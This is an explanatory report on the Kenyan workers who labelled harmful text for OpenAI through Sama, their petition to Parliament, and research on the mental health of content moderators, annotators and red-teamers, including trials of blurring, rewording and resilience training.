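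The same economists ran a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those given the training and a job referral to Sama later earned 37% more than the comparison group, while training without the referral made no difference. So a job at Sama could leave people better off financially. But the trial covered Sama's ordinary data work, and earnings don't measure how reading about abuse affects a person.

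Nobody disputes that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this had to cover buildings, equipment, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders as well as annotators. An outsourcing firm does have such costs, but Sama gave no breakdown, so we can't tell how much of the difference was profit.

Both accounts of the counselling may be partly true. A firm can offer a therapist at any hour and still set targets that leave workers no time to see one. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said pressure to produce more made sessions rare. One also said Sama's managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions, which Sama's account does not explain. Mathenge told TheWrap that the counsellor who eventually came seemed unqualified and asked basic questions such as "What is your name?" Okinyi thought the counsellors didn't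 understand what this kind of work does to people.

Sama workers later told Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores employers on working conditions, that compulsory wellness sessions could fall outside their paid hours. Sama then changed its overtime policy to count the sessions as paid time. Fairwork interviewed 32 workers years after the OpenAI work had ended, and didn't try to choose a representative sample. The workers' complaint makes the earlier one, about the conflict between counselling and output, more believable but doesn't confirm it.

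OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health. Its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual counselling, limited exposure to explicit content and let workers refuse tasks without penalty. The company did not claim to have checked any of this during the work. OpenAI told TheWrap that when it asked Sama for more information about working conditions, Sama replied that it was leaving content moderation.

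### How the work ended

In February 2022 Sama began a trial of a separate project for OpenAI, to collect sexual and violent images. According to a billing document, OpenAI paid $787.50 for a sample of 1,400 images, some of which were in OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said the original agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI's instructions referred to it only after the work had started. OpenAI called this a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files, so it couldn't confirm what was in them.

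OpenAI did not tell Perrigo what the images were for, but said it did not need images of child sexual abuse for its "pretraining filters". This suggests that it may have needed the other images for them. If so, this project was also for filtering training data.

Sama says that it stopped the image work at once and gave notice on everything else it was doing for OpenAI. Four employees recalled managers telling them instead that an earlier article by Perrigo had prompted the decision. The article, which TIME published on 14 February, was about the Sama employees who moderated content for Facebook. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote to senior colleagues that the company would be "winding down the OpenAI work". Sama later gave the Guardian another reason, that it wanted to concentrate on labelling images for computer vision. The timing suggests that the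 bad publicity mattered, but the image project went wrong in the same few weeks, and both could have contributed.

Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months before the contracts were due to end. Because the contracts ended early, OpenAI didn't pay the full $200,000. It said they were worth about $150,000.

The end of the work was only a partial relief for the workers, because most moved to other projects without the $70 monthly bonus and some lost their jobs. One said they had told Sama's managers that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Former workers later complained of abrupt dismissal, while Sama said it had given full notice and offered everyone the chance to join another project. It offered Alex Kairu a new role labelling pictures of cars. He told Rowe that his mental health was already getting worse by then, and that he wished someone had asked him what he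 was going through.

### What the workers say it did to them

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said that the work had left them mentally scarred. One, quoted in his original article, described recurring visions of a scene he had read. In CJR's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Perrigo explains that he took some time to see that reading could do this much damage, because he was used to interviewing people who had watched violent videos. Another annotator told him, in his paraphrase, that text read day after day for months "seeps into your brain".

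Okinyi and Mathenge later spoke under their own names. Okinyi described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. After reading about rapists, he began to avoid people and imagine sinister things about those around him. His wife, who was pregnant, told him he had changed, and left. Mathenge noticed his team becoming withdrawn and reluctant to come to work. They ended their days with a group call to tell one another about the worst things they had read.

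Both men were also proud of their work. Mathenge told TheWrap that he and his colleagues were "very proud", and Okinyi compared himself to a soldier who takes bullets for other people. This makes it harder to dismiss their accounts as hostility to OpenAI or to the technology.

These are the workers' own descriptions, not clinical findings, and the people who speak to journalists may be the ones who suffered most. Perrigo interviewed four of about three dozen workers, or of 51 by the former workers' count. He kept their names secret, so some may be the same people who later spoke publicly. Still, the workers' accounts agree closely, and Hao reached the same conclusion about the harm after her own interviews in Kenya. Kenyan workers also told CBS News that some projects for Meta and OpenAI had harmed them mentally, although the worker CBS describes in most detail was dealing with material from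 social media.

The case is little evidence of how common such conditions were in the industry, since other firms may have treated their workers better or worse. OpenAI does not name its outsourcing firms, and Perrigo told CJR that Sama was the only one known to have done this work for ChatGPT. Annotators can also have problems other than disturbing text. Hao met a Kenyan woman whose material was not especially upsetting, but who waited months for tasks and worked up to 22 hours at a stretch when they came.

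### The petition to Parliament

In July 2023 four former workers, including Okinyi, Mathenge and Kairu, asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They wanted the inquiry to cover other outsourcing firms too, and to examine why the labour ministry had failed to protect young Kenyans. According to Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content*, they also asked for exploitative companies to lose their licences and for a law on outsourcing harmful work. They wanted Kenya's occupational health law to list exposure to harmful content as a hazard. They had not sued Sama at that point.

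The petition says the workers received no "psychosocial support" and developed severe illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and paranoia. Taken literally, the claim about support goes further than the interviews, in which workers described counselling that was rare or poor.

In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, OpenAI acknowledged that this was "challenging work", called the annotators' efforts "immensely valuable" and said that it had its own ethical and wellness standards for them. It did not respond to the claims about illness or offer a remedy. It declined to comment to the Guardian. In The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*, Sama described its work with OpenAI as a "pilot project" that it had not completed, though its staff had labelled text for months under three contracts.

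Cori Crider, the director of Foxglove, a British legal charity that supported the petitioners, did not expect a quick answer from the government. It is unclear whether Parliament ever answered. A bill on outsourcing firms came before Parliament in 2024. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presents it as a way to hold the firms responsible for their workers' complaints, while Fairwork warned that it could limit the firms' liability. Thirty-five workers went to court to challenge the bill, and Parliament was still considering it in 2025.

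Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November 2026. Its campaign mainly concerned Meta's moderators, but the ChatGPT workers had made two of those three demands in 2023.

By then Sama was closing. According to Vota, it had issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi in April 2026, after Meta ended a contract. In November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had written to tell its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. If Parliament takes up the petition, Sama, one of the two companies named in it, may no longer exist.

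## What does reviewing harmful material do to people?

People who labelled text for OpenAI in Nairobi described insomnia, panic attacks and visions they couldn't get rid of. A few accounts can't show how common such symptoms are among reviewers, or how often the work causes them. Psychologists have mostly studied those questions in content moderators, many of whom look at images and video. It is now fairly clear that many moderators are distressed, but much less clear how many are ill. There is hardly any evidence about people who only read model outputs.

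### PTSD, secondary trauma and burnout

A diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires a certain set of symptoms and an event involving actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, sort the symptoms into four groups: intrusion (unwanted, involuntary thoughts), avoidance of reminders of the event, negative emotions such as guilt and fear, and hyper-arousal (including irritability, poor sleep and constant watchfulness).

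A person doesn't have to have been present at such events. The criteria in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, also include repeated or extreme exposure to their details, as with police officers who deal with child abuse. Exposure through television, films, pictures or other electronic media counts only if it is part of the person's work, so violent videos that a moderator reviews on the job can count toward the diagnosis.

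Most studies call secondary trauma "secondary traumatic stress". Its symptoms are much the same as those of PTSD, but it comes from contact with other people's suffering. A moderator might, for example, have nightmares about a video. Some researchers distinguish it from vicarious trauma, a harmful change in how someone sees themselves, other people and the world, such as coming to believe that no adult can be trusted near a child. According to *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, the literature often treats the two as the same thing. Severe secondary trauma from work can meet the definition of PTSD, but most surveys only measure how bad the symptoms are and don't diagnose anyone.

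Burnout consists of emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a shrinking sense of accomplishment. It can occur without exposure to disturbing material, for example in someone who answers billing complaints all day.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) explains the trauma symptoms by social fear learning, in which people learn what is dangerous by watching others come to harm. Someone who sees a bad crash on television may sensibly start to avoid that junction. But a moderator who watches attack after attack may come to associate danger with things that are nearly always safe, such as a playground, and those things can then set off memories of the material. Fear learned this way is generally less likely to turn into lasting illness than fear from a direct threat, and only about 4% of people exposed to potentially traumatic events of any kind develop PTSD. But moderators see an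 unusual quantity of this material, which can run to hundreds or thousands of items a day.

In *A model for secondary traumatic stress following workplace exposure to traumatic material*, Woodhams and Duran (2024) propose a fuller model for analysts in criminal justice and at social media companies. It builds on Ehlers and Clark's account of PTSD, in which the disorder persists because the way a person remembers and interprets the event makes the danger still feel present.

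The usual explanation of burnout has more to do with workload. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, use a model in which stress arises when the demands of a job exceed the worker's resources. *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* cites studies of related jobs that trace secondary trauma in child abuse investigators and social workers to the material, and burnout to heavy caseloads and short deadlines. The two causes overlap, though, because short deadlines also mean that workers see more of the material each day.

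### How many moderators are distressed, and how many are ill?

In 2021 nobody had measured how common PTSD was among the world's estimated 100,000 paid moderators. *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* (Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the available evidence, which was largely journalism, workers' open letters and studies of other occupations. One journalist, Casey Newton, had interviewed more than 100 moderators and believed that a significant number got PTSD. Steiger's team warned that people who talk to journalists may have more symptoms than those who don't. The warning is sound, though two of the team had a conflict of interest because they worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that employs moderators.

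Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2023), in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, interviewed 11 paid moderators whose work exposed them to child sexual abuse material. They described intrusive thoughts about the material, which similar situations could trigger. They also described avoiding children and feeling anxious, cynical and detached. These experiences closely match the standard description of secondary trauma. But 11 people exposed to such extreme material don't represent moderators in general.

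Spence's group then ran an anonymous online survey of 167 moderators, reported in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*. The main measure was the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of the moderators, 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range and 6.9% were in the healthy range. Nearly half (47.6%) scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. The average in the general population is 4.7, according to a study that Spence and DeMarco cite. Moderators who saw something distressing every day had more distress and secondary trauma than those who did so less than once a month.

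The survey spread through social media and professional networks, so the researchers couldn't know how many moderators had ignored it, and those who were suffering may have been the most eager to answer. To avoid this problem, Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators at a single company, where 160 of about 200 took part. Most were men, most lived in Asia, and they had spent less than two years in the job on average. Of these moderators, 24.4% had moderate-to-severe distress and about 34% reached the level associated with depression. Those figures are lower than in the earlier survey, perhaps because fewer healthy moderators opted out, but they are still high. In a study of students that the paper cites, 17.2% were in the moderate-to-severe range.

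Daily exposure was again associated with worse symptoms. Moderators exposed every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those exposed weekly or monthly. Even so, about a third of the daily group scored in the healthy or low range.

In the same survey, moderators who tackled problems directly, such as by planning what to do next, had less distress and less secondary trauma, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, had more of both. The group's earlier study of coping found a similar pattern. Avoidance may make people worse, or people who are already unwell may have little energy for anything else. The paper links coping aimed at the emotions themselves to both less distress and more distress, so it doesn't show whether this kind of coping helps.

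Diagnosing PTSD requires an interviewer to establish what the symptoms are and what they relate to, which a high score on a distress questionnaire cannot do. Gauthier and colleagues conducted diagnostic interviews with 19 moderators in the Seattle area and with 26 people in data labelling or technical support who did not expect to see disturbing material. They also gave questionnaires to both groups, and to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, the Philippines, Mexico and Colombia. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

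| Share of each group with | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison workers (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | no interviews | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | no interviews | 15.8% | 0% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
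| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Five of the 19 US moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but only one had the disorder according to the interview. If the questionnaire overcounts as much for the international moderators, their true rate would be nearer 5% than 26%. Five people are a poor basis for that correction, but it gives an idea of how much the estimated rate depends on the instrument. The paper also reports a rate of 47.8% for the international group and at one point applies it to the whole sample, but that figure covers only the 90 people who reported an event serious enough to qualify for the diagnosis.

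The interviews did find more illness among the moderators. Three of them had a current mood disorder and none of the comparison workers did. The paper reports this as an eightfold risk, but three cases are weak evidence for such a large difference. Eleven moderators and seven comparison workers had experienced major depression at some point in their lives, but some of the moderators' episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed on depression.

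The most striking difference was in the severity of PTSD symptoms, and part of it seems to come from the method. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had experienced a qualifying traumatic event. They counted such an event for all 19 moderators but for only one of the 26 comparison workers, so the other 25 appear to have been averaged in as zeros. The comparison workers weren't especially healthy either, as their drinking shows. Technical support is stressful too, and a comparison with a calmer office job might have produced a bigger gap.

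Even a low rate of PTSD would leave some people very ill. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years of moderating material that included sexual assault and child abuse. She had daily panic attacks, nightmares and intrusive images. She feared intensely for her son's safety but avoided him. Therapy and an antidepressant helped, but most of her symptoms persisted.

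The most reassuring figures come from *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 311 TaskUs moderators up to three times during roughly their first 16 months. Average secondary trauma stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, where 22 or below counts as low, and burnout rose by about one point. But the researchers worked for TaskUs, which had screened these moderators for resilience before hiring them and offered them resilience training, and the study had no comparison group. Only 131 people had a third survey, and they had begun with slightly less secondary trauma than the full group (20.2 against 21.1). The study doesn't show whether the others had quit, hadn't yet been there long enough or didn't reply, so it could have missed the people the work harmed most.

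### The diagnoses in Nairobi

Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that a psychiatrist had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya with PTSD and other conditions. They had worked through Sama, which also supplied OpenAI's labellers. On 4 December 2024, a law firm filed the reports of the psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, in a suit against Meta and Sama.

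Kanyanya examined 140 moderators, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, which quotes his affidavit that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists the diagnoses as severe PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content* reports that 81% had severe PTSD symptoms. If these counts are right, nearly everyone Kanyanya examined received some diagnosis.

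The 81% figure comes from moderators who were examined for a lawsuit, so it shouldn't be read as the rate of PTSD among all of Facebook's moderators in Nairobi. Moderators with bad symptoms had more reason to join the suit, and both they and the side that filed the reports stood to gain from a diagnosis. The figure is also hard to compare with others, because the questionnaire and the interview gave very different results in Seattle. And without a record of the moderators' health before they took the job, it is hard to separate the effects of the work from those of earlier trauma or the strain of a long legal fight by examining them a year after they left.

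None of this is a reason to think that the symptoms were invented. A senior hospital psychiatrist attested to the findings in an affidavit, and the persistence of the symptoms fits the Barcelona case. Even if every other moderator at the site was well, 81% of 140 is about 113 people, which is a large number with severe symptoms from a single workplace.

### Is it the material or the job?

Moderators usually complain about their working conditions as well as the material they see. In open letters that Steiger and colleagues summarise, moderators objected to high targets for speed and accuracy, low wages, poor counselling, outsourcing and the ban on discussing their work in public. One letter described a "Big Brother environment". Gonzalez and Matias cite reports of one platform where moderators had to review 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, and another where they had 55 seconds for each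 case. One moderator said constant accuracy checks were as much of a strain as a quota.

How to protect reviewers depends on whether the working conditions or the material itself harms them. If the conditions are the cause, an employer can improve them and keep the work, but if the material is, better management will help only so far, and the remedy is for people to see less of it.

The symptoms suggest that the material itself harms moderators. Quotas don't explain why moderators would fear for their children, and the intrusive thoughts described in Spence's interviews were about the abuse. Both of the group's surveys also found more secondary trauma among moderators who were exposed to the material daily.

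But in the first survey, the effect of exposure stopped being statistically significant once the researchers accounted for whether moderators had supportive colleagues, got feedback on how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. The researchers conclude that support and feedback soften the impact of the material. The analysis doesn't quite show that, because they added support to the calculation as a separate influence and didn't test whether exposure did less harm to people with good support than to people without it. The result could equally mean that moderators who see the worst material also tend to have the worst workplaces, or that distressed people find their colleagues less supportive and feel worse about taking breaks.

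Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and the number of hours a day moderators spent on distressing material. Most of the moderators spent about four hours or less, probably because employers capped the time, so the study could hardly have detected the effects of eight hours. A poor workplace culture was associated with worse depression in both the international and US samples, but not with worse PTSD symptoms. This fits older research on investigators and social workers, which attributed trauma to the material and exhaustion and low mood to the job.

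Their strongest predictor, ahead of both of these, was how often a person had negative thoughts such as "I'm a loser". Such a thought is practically a symptom of depression already, so the finding is weak evidence that some personalities are more vulnerable. The thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later, but the analysis doesn't seem to have adjusted for how ill people were at the start, and people who are depressed often still are three months later.

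The study's data allow a rough comparison by pay, which the paper doesn't make. More than half of the US moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while nearly four in five of the international ones earned $30,000 or less. Yet about the same share of each group scored above the cut-offs for PTSD and depression, so good pay evidently doesn't fully protect people. It may still help, since the US moderators had similar rates despite spending more time on distressing material (4.7 hours a day against 3.0), and the real pay gap is smaller than the dollar figures suggest because $30,000 buys much more in Manila than in Seattle. Spence's first survey can't show whether pay helps because it didn't cover who employed people or on what terms, which also leaves job insecurity more or less unstudied.

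The evidence on secrecy is slightly better. Many moderators sign agreements not to discuss their work. In the international sample, those who had told fewer people about the job had worse symptoms of PTSD and depression. The agreements could plausibly worsen symptoms by cutting moderators off from friends and family. But some moderators keep quiet to avoid burdening those close to them, so more upsetting work could explain both the silence and the worse symptoms.

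Moderation can also be better for people than their previous job. Of the 89 moderators in Spence and DeMarco's survey who had moved from customer support, half thought their wellbeing had improved. This may be because the company gave its moderators a specially designed wellbeing service, or because dealing with angry customers was worse than most people imagine.

### Does this apply to people who work on AI?

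Red-teamers and people who annotate toxic text do work that resembles moderation, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that red-teaming could carry similar risks. Their study included no red-teamers, and it included data labellers only in the comparison group, because they had no reason to expect anything upsetting. Labelling itself is probably not harmful, but the study doesn't show what happens to people who label descriptions of rape or torture all day.

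Existing studies are of limited help in judging how harmful text affects reviewers because they combine formats. Gauthier's definition of a moderator covers people who review text, photos, audio or video, and none of the surveys gives separate results for those who only read. The closest evidence is from Spence and DeMarco's sample, in which more than three-quarters of moderators saw hate speech. Their employer seems to be a games company, where players type much of the abuse. Gonzalez and Matias also cite research that links work on hate speech to intrusive thoughts and hyper-vigilance. So text can probably do some harm, but these findings don't show how it compares with video.

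Text may be less distressing to review than images or video, because a reader doesn't hear screams or see faces and can skim. But readers also picture what they read. In Gauthier's international sample, people who habitually think in vivid mental images had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms, which suggests one way a written description could stay with someone. The link was not confirmed in the much smaller US sample.

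*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a more directly relevant experiment, in which researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. They told participants to give electric shocks to a simulated woman whenever she made a mistake on a memory test. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. Their reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, though still above their resting level. The experiment covered only a single laboratory session, so it shows a short-term stress response rather than a lasting disorder.

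The DSM-5 criteria for PTSD refer to exposure to the details of traumatic events, but a story of abuse invented by a model may not describe any real event. It is therefore unclear whether someone made ill by thousands of such stories would qualify for a diagnosis, even with every listed symptom. Knowing that a story is invented might protect the reader, but Gonzalez and Matias point out that reviewers may not know the material is generated. In that case, they will presumably react to it as they would to a real account.

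Red-teamers know that harmful material is coming because they provoke it, and they also have to think up the requests. A red-teamer testing whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist, keep going until the model produces the propaganda, record it, and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor". They argue that actively helping to produce the material can lead to moral injury, which is guilt and shame over having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's deepest beliefs. Moderators can suffer it too, but they mostly look at what other people have made.

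Pendse and colleagues rely mostly on analogy. American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence they had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have raised rates of depression and anxiety. These findings are real, but they concern people who kill, which is very different from typing at a chatbot to make it safer. Pendse and colleagues recognise this difference and use the virtual-reality experiment to try to address it. They are less careful with the evidence on moderators. They state that 93.1% of the people in Spence's survey had moderate to severe distress, but the correct figure is 34.6%, and 93.1% is the share who scored anywhere outside the healthy range.

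Red-teamers' own accounts are more persuasive than the analogies. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had tested AI systems, wrote in the Boston Globe that the work "takes a deep emotional toll", and described a violent image that they expected to remember for far too long. In an interview study that Pendse and colleagues cite, red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hyper-vigilance. But when Anthropic asked the crowdworkers in its early red-teaming project how they felt about the tasks, they were positive. These differing accounts may well all be accurate, because red-teaming covers everything from tricking a chatbot into swearing to spending weeks on sexual violence, and nobody has worked out where in that range the work starts to harm people.

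Crowdworkers who label text are even harder to study, because many find tasks one at a time on open platforms and have no employer to notice if something is wrong. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design such tasks. The designers mostly relied on their own sense of what would upset someone, and often learned of harm only afterwards, from indirect signs in workers' responses. Qian and colleagues also note that as software takes over routine labelling, a growing share of the work left for people involves complex and sensitive material. If so, the typical annotation job is getting worse even as people do less labelling overall.

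### What nobody has measured

None of these studies tested people before they started reviewing. The earliest measurements, at TaskUs, came about two months into the job on average, by which time some moderators could already have had symptoms or left. Without a starting point, the studies can't show how much of the depression in Seattle or the PTSD in Nairobi the work caused. TaskUs could run a better study. It already gives applicants a psychological test before it hires them, so it could add a standard measure of trauma, repeat it every few months, and keep contacting people after they quit.

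Comparison groups are nearly as scarce. The only one in these studies is Gauthier's group of 26 labellers and support workers. For AI work, the most useful comparison would be between annotators who read only disturbing model outputs and annotators at the same firm, on the same pay and quotas, who read harmless ones. That single study would separate the effects of the material from those of the job, and the effects of text from those of video. No study of people who review only model outputs has made a comparison like this.

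The questionnaires also need improvement. Gonzalez and Matias screened 1,673 papers and reviewed 143 that tested psychological measures in related occupations. They found 12 measures that researchers could adapt for reviewers, but also serious gaps in the evidence that these measures work in the regions where reviewing is common. A cut-off score chosen for patients in one country may misclassify people in another. For example, Spence and DeMarco suspect that moderators in Asia may underreport distress because workplaces there often value emotional restraint.

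Researchers generally need a company's cooperation to reach its reviewers. The company whose reviewers Spence and DeMarco studied wouldn't let them share the data, so nobody else can check the results. They acknowledge that firms keep such research private because a study that finds employees ill can be used as evidence in court.

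## What protects reviewers, and who is held responsible for the harm?

Employers can blur images, schedule breaks, pay for counsellors and train moderators in resilience. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures on working moderators. Most trials use paid members of the public, who act as moderators for an hour or less. Trials this short can show whether a measure eases a bad mood, but not whether it prevents an illness that takes months to develop.

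### Blurring and greying images

Removing colour or detail from an image ought to make it less upsetting, and Meta lets its moderators turn images grey or blur them. In 2019 Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tried both methods on moderators doing live review work for Google. The moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, and then 76 of them reviewed grey images and 37 reviewed blurred ones for another two weeks.

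Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* that moderators had more positive feelings with grey images and fewer with blurred ones, which they found frustrating to work with. Neither method changed their negative feelings, though the trial was probably too small to detect a modest effect. The moderators also knew what had changed, so some of the improvement with grey images may have come from expecting to feel better.

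Blurring can also make reviewers less accurate. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked crowdworkers to sort images into sexual, violent and safe ones. When workers couldn't remove the blur, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points with a medium blur and about 27 with a strong one. When they could reveal part of an image by clicking on it or moving the mouse over it, they were about as accurate as with no blur. Workers who could adjust the blur with a slider reported more positive feelings than those who saw the original images. But each worker judged only nine images, three of them harmless, so the experiment can't show how reviewers would feel after a week of this work.

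Lewitzka and colleagues ran a longer simulation with 309 people, few of whom had ever been moderators. Each person judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, against a version of Facebook's rules, and was randomly assigned to see them unaltered, in grey, or blurred. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. Afterwards, people read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images involuntarily came to mind. Those who had seen the unaltered images reported slightly fewer of these intrusions than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

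In a second experiment, 365 people chose how to view the images. About 70% chose to see them unaltered, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. Most of the people who chose grey or blurred images thought this had softened the experience, yet their mood and anxiety were no better than anyone else's. Those who viewed blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may have cancelled out the benefit, but the researchers didn't test this.

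The two teams' results may be compatible. Lewitzka's participants made one choice for the whole set, while those in Das's slider group could adjust every image, so control over each image may help more than the blur itself. Nobody has tested this idea on working moderators. For video, *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that turning the footage into a cartoon, or mixing in pleasant videos, significantly reduced reviewers' negative emotions.

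### Rewording hateful text

Annotators of model outputs mostly read text, and blurring a sentence only makes it illegible. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried changing the words instead. Their system covers the name of the attacked group in grey and replaces offensive expressions with milder ones. For example, a comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall" becomes one blaming a hidden group for Korea's "embarrassing moment". A moderator can click on either change to see the original.

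Park and colleagues tested this on 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community. Each person judged the same 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. One group saw the original comments, a second saw them with the targets hidden, and a third saw them in the milder wording. The fourth group saw them with both changes and could reveal the originals.

| Average for each group of 20 | Original | Target hidden | Milder wording | Both, with originals on request |
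|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional balance before (−24 to 24) | 12.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Emotional balance after | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Fatigue before (higher is worse) | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Fatigue after | 9.1 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 10.5 |
| Rated severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Correct decisions | 79% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% | 67% | 71% |
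| Minutes taken | 18 | 18 | 26 | 25 |

The changes made the comments seem less hateful, but people's mood worsened about as much in every group, and the differences in fatigue weren't statistically significant. Accuracy didn't measurably decline. According to the paper's abstract, the system slightly increased the share of hateful comments caught, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

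As with the blurred images, people felt more protected than the measurements suggest. Three-quarters of those who saw the milder wording agreed that it protected their wellbeing. In interviews, some said that hiding the target kept them from absorbing the commenter's prejudices, or would spare them if the insult was aimed at their own group. The questionnaires on mood and fatigue weren't designed to detect a slow change of opinion, so the protection against absorbing prejudices could be real. With only 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on mood.

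The clearest drawback was that people took about 40% longer with the milder wording, perhaps because some of the replacement phrases read oddly. An employer would have to either keep the same daily target, which would put more pressure on reviewers, or lower it and pay for more hours to get the same work done.

The experiment also relied on people to mark the targets and the offensive words beforehand. A language model suggested milder phrases, and the researchers picked the best three for each comment. In a live system, software would have to do all of this on text that nobody had read, and its mistakes could mislead the moderator. Rewording is unsuitable for some AI work. An annotator can probably tell from a softened passage that it describes sexual violence, but someone deciding which of two answers is ruder needs the actual words.

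### Limits, breaks and training

None of these trials varied how much harmful material people saw in a day, although moderators exposed to it daily had the worst symptoms in the surveys by Spence's group. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) recommends software that prompts moderators to take a break after a certain time on sensitive material, or after something especially severe, and lets them adjust these settings. The proposal is sensible but untested. A company could test a limit fairly easily by randomly assigning some moderators to two hours of the worst material a day and others to four.

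Studies of whether pleasant images and videos help reviewers have had mixed results. In *Awe versus aww* (2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented text posts and saw pleasant images during their breaks. The images didn't help. According to *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026), they made stress and emotional distress worse. People who had moderated for longer also reacted more negatively to the task, and the researchers think this accumulated strain may outweigh most of the benefit of a pleasant picture. The mixed results may reflect differences in the tasks or in the reviewers' experience.

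Some journalists advise each other to imagine a sheet of bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this advice by asking 100 people to follow it while judging disturbing images and comparing them with 102 who received no such instruction. The imagined glass had no detectable effect on mood, anxiety or intrusive memories. The technique costs nothing, but an employer who recommends it might wrongly think the problem is solved.

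The longest trials on working moderators have tested resilience training. McDonough and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Steiger and colleagues, which followed moderators through a three-month programme. Burnout and secondary trauma stayed stable, while resilience and satisfaction from helping others fell slightly but stayed in the normal range. Savio and colleagues also found small but significant declines in resilience and satisfaction among the TaskUs moderators they surveyed.

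Participants in the resilience programme ended up slightly less resilient. The decline might have been steeper without the training, or the training might have done nothing. Savio's study had no untrained group, so we can't tell which. A company could find out by staggering the start of the programme and comparing moderators who have started it with those still waiting.

Counselling has better general evidence behind it, because there are effective therapies for trauma. But therapy treats people who are already ill, and it only helps those who can get it. Qian and colleagues note that workplace therapy and resilience programmes rarely reach people who pick up single tasks online.

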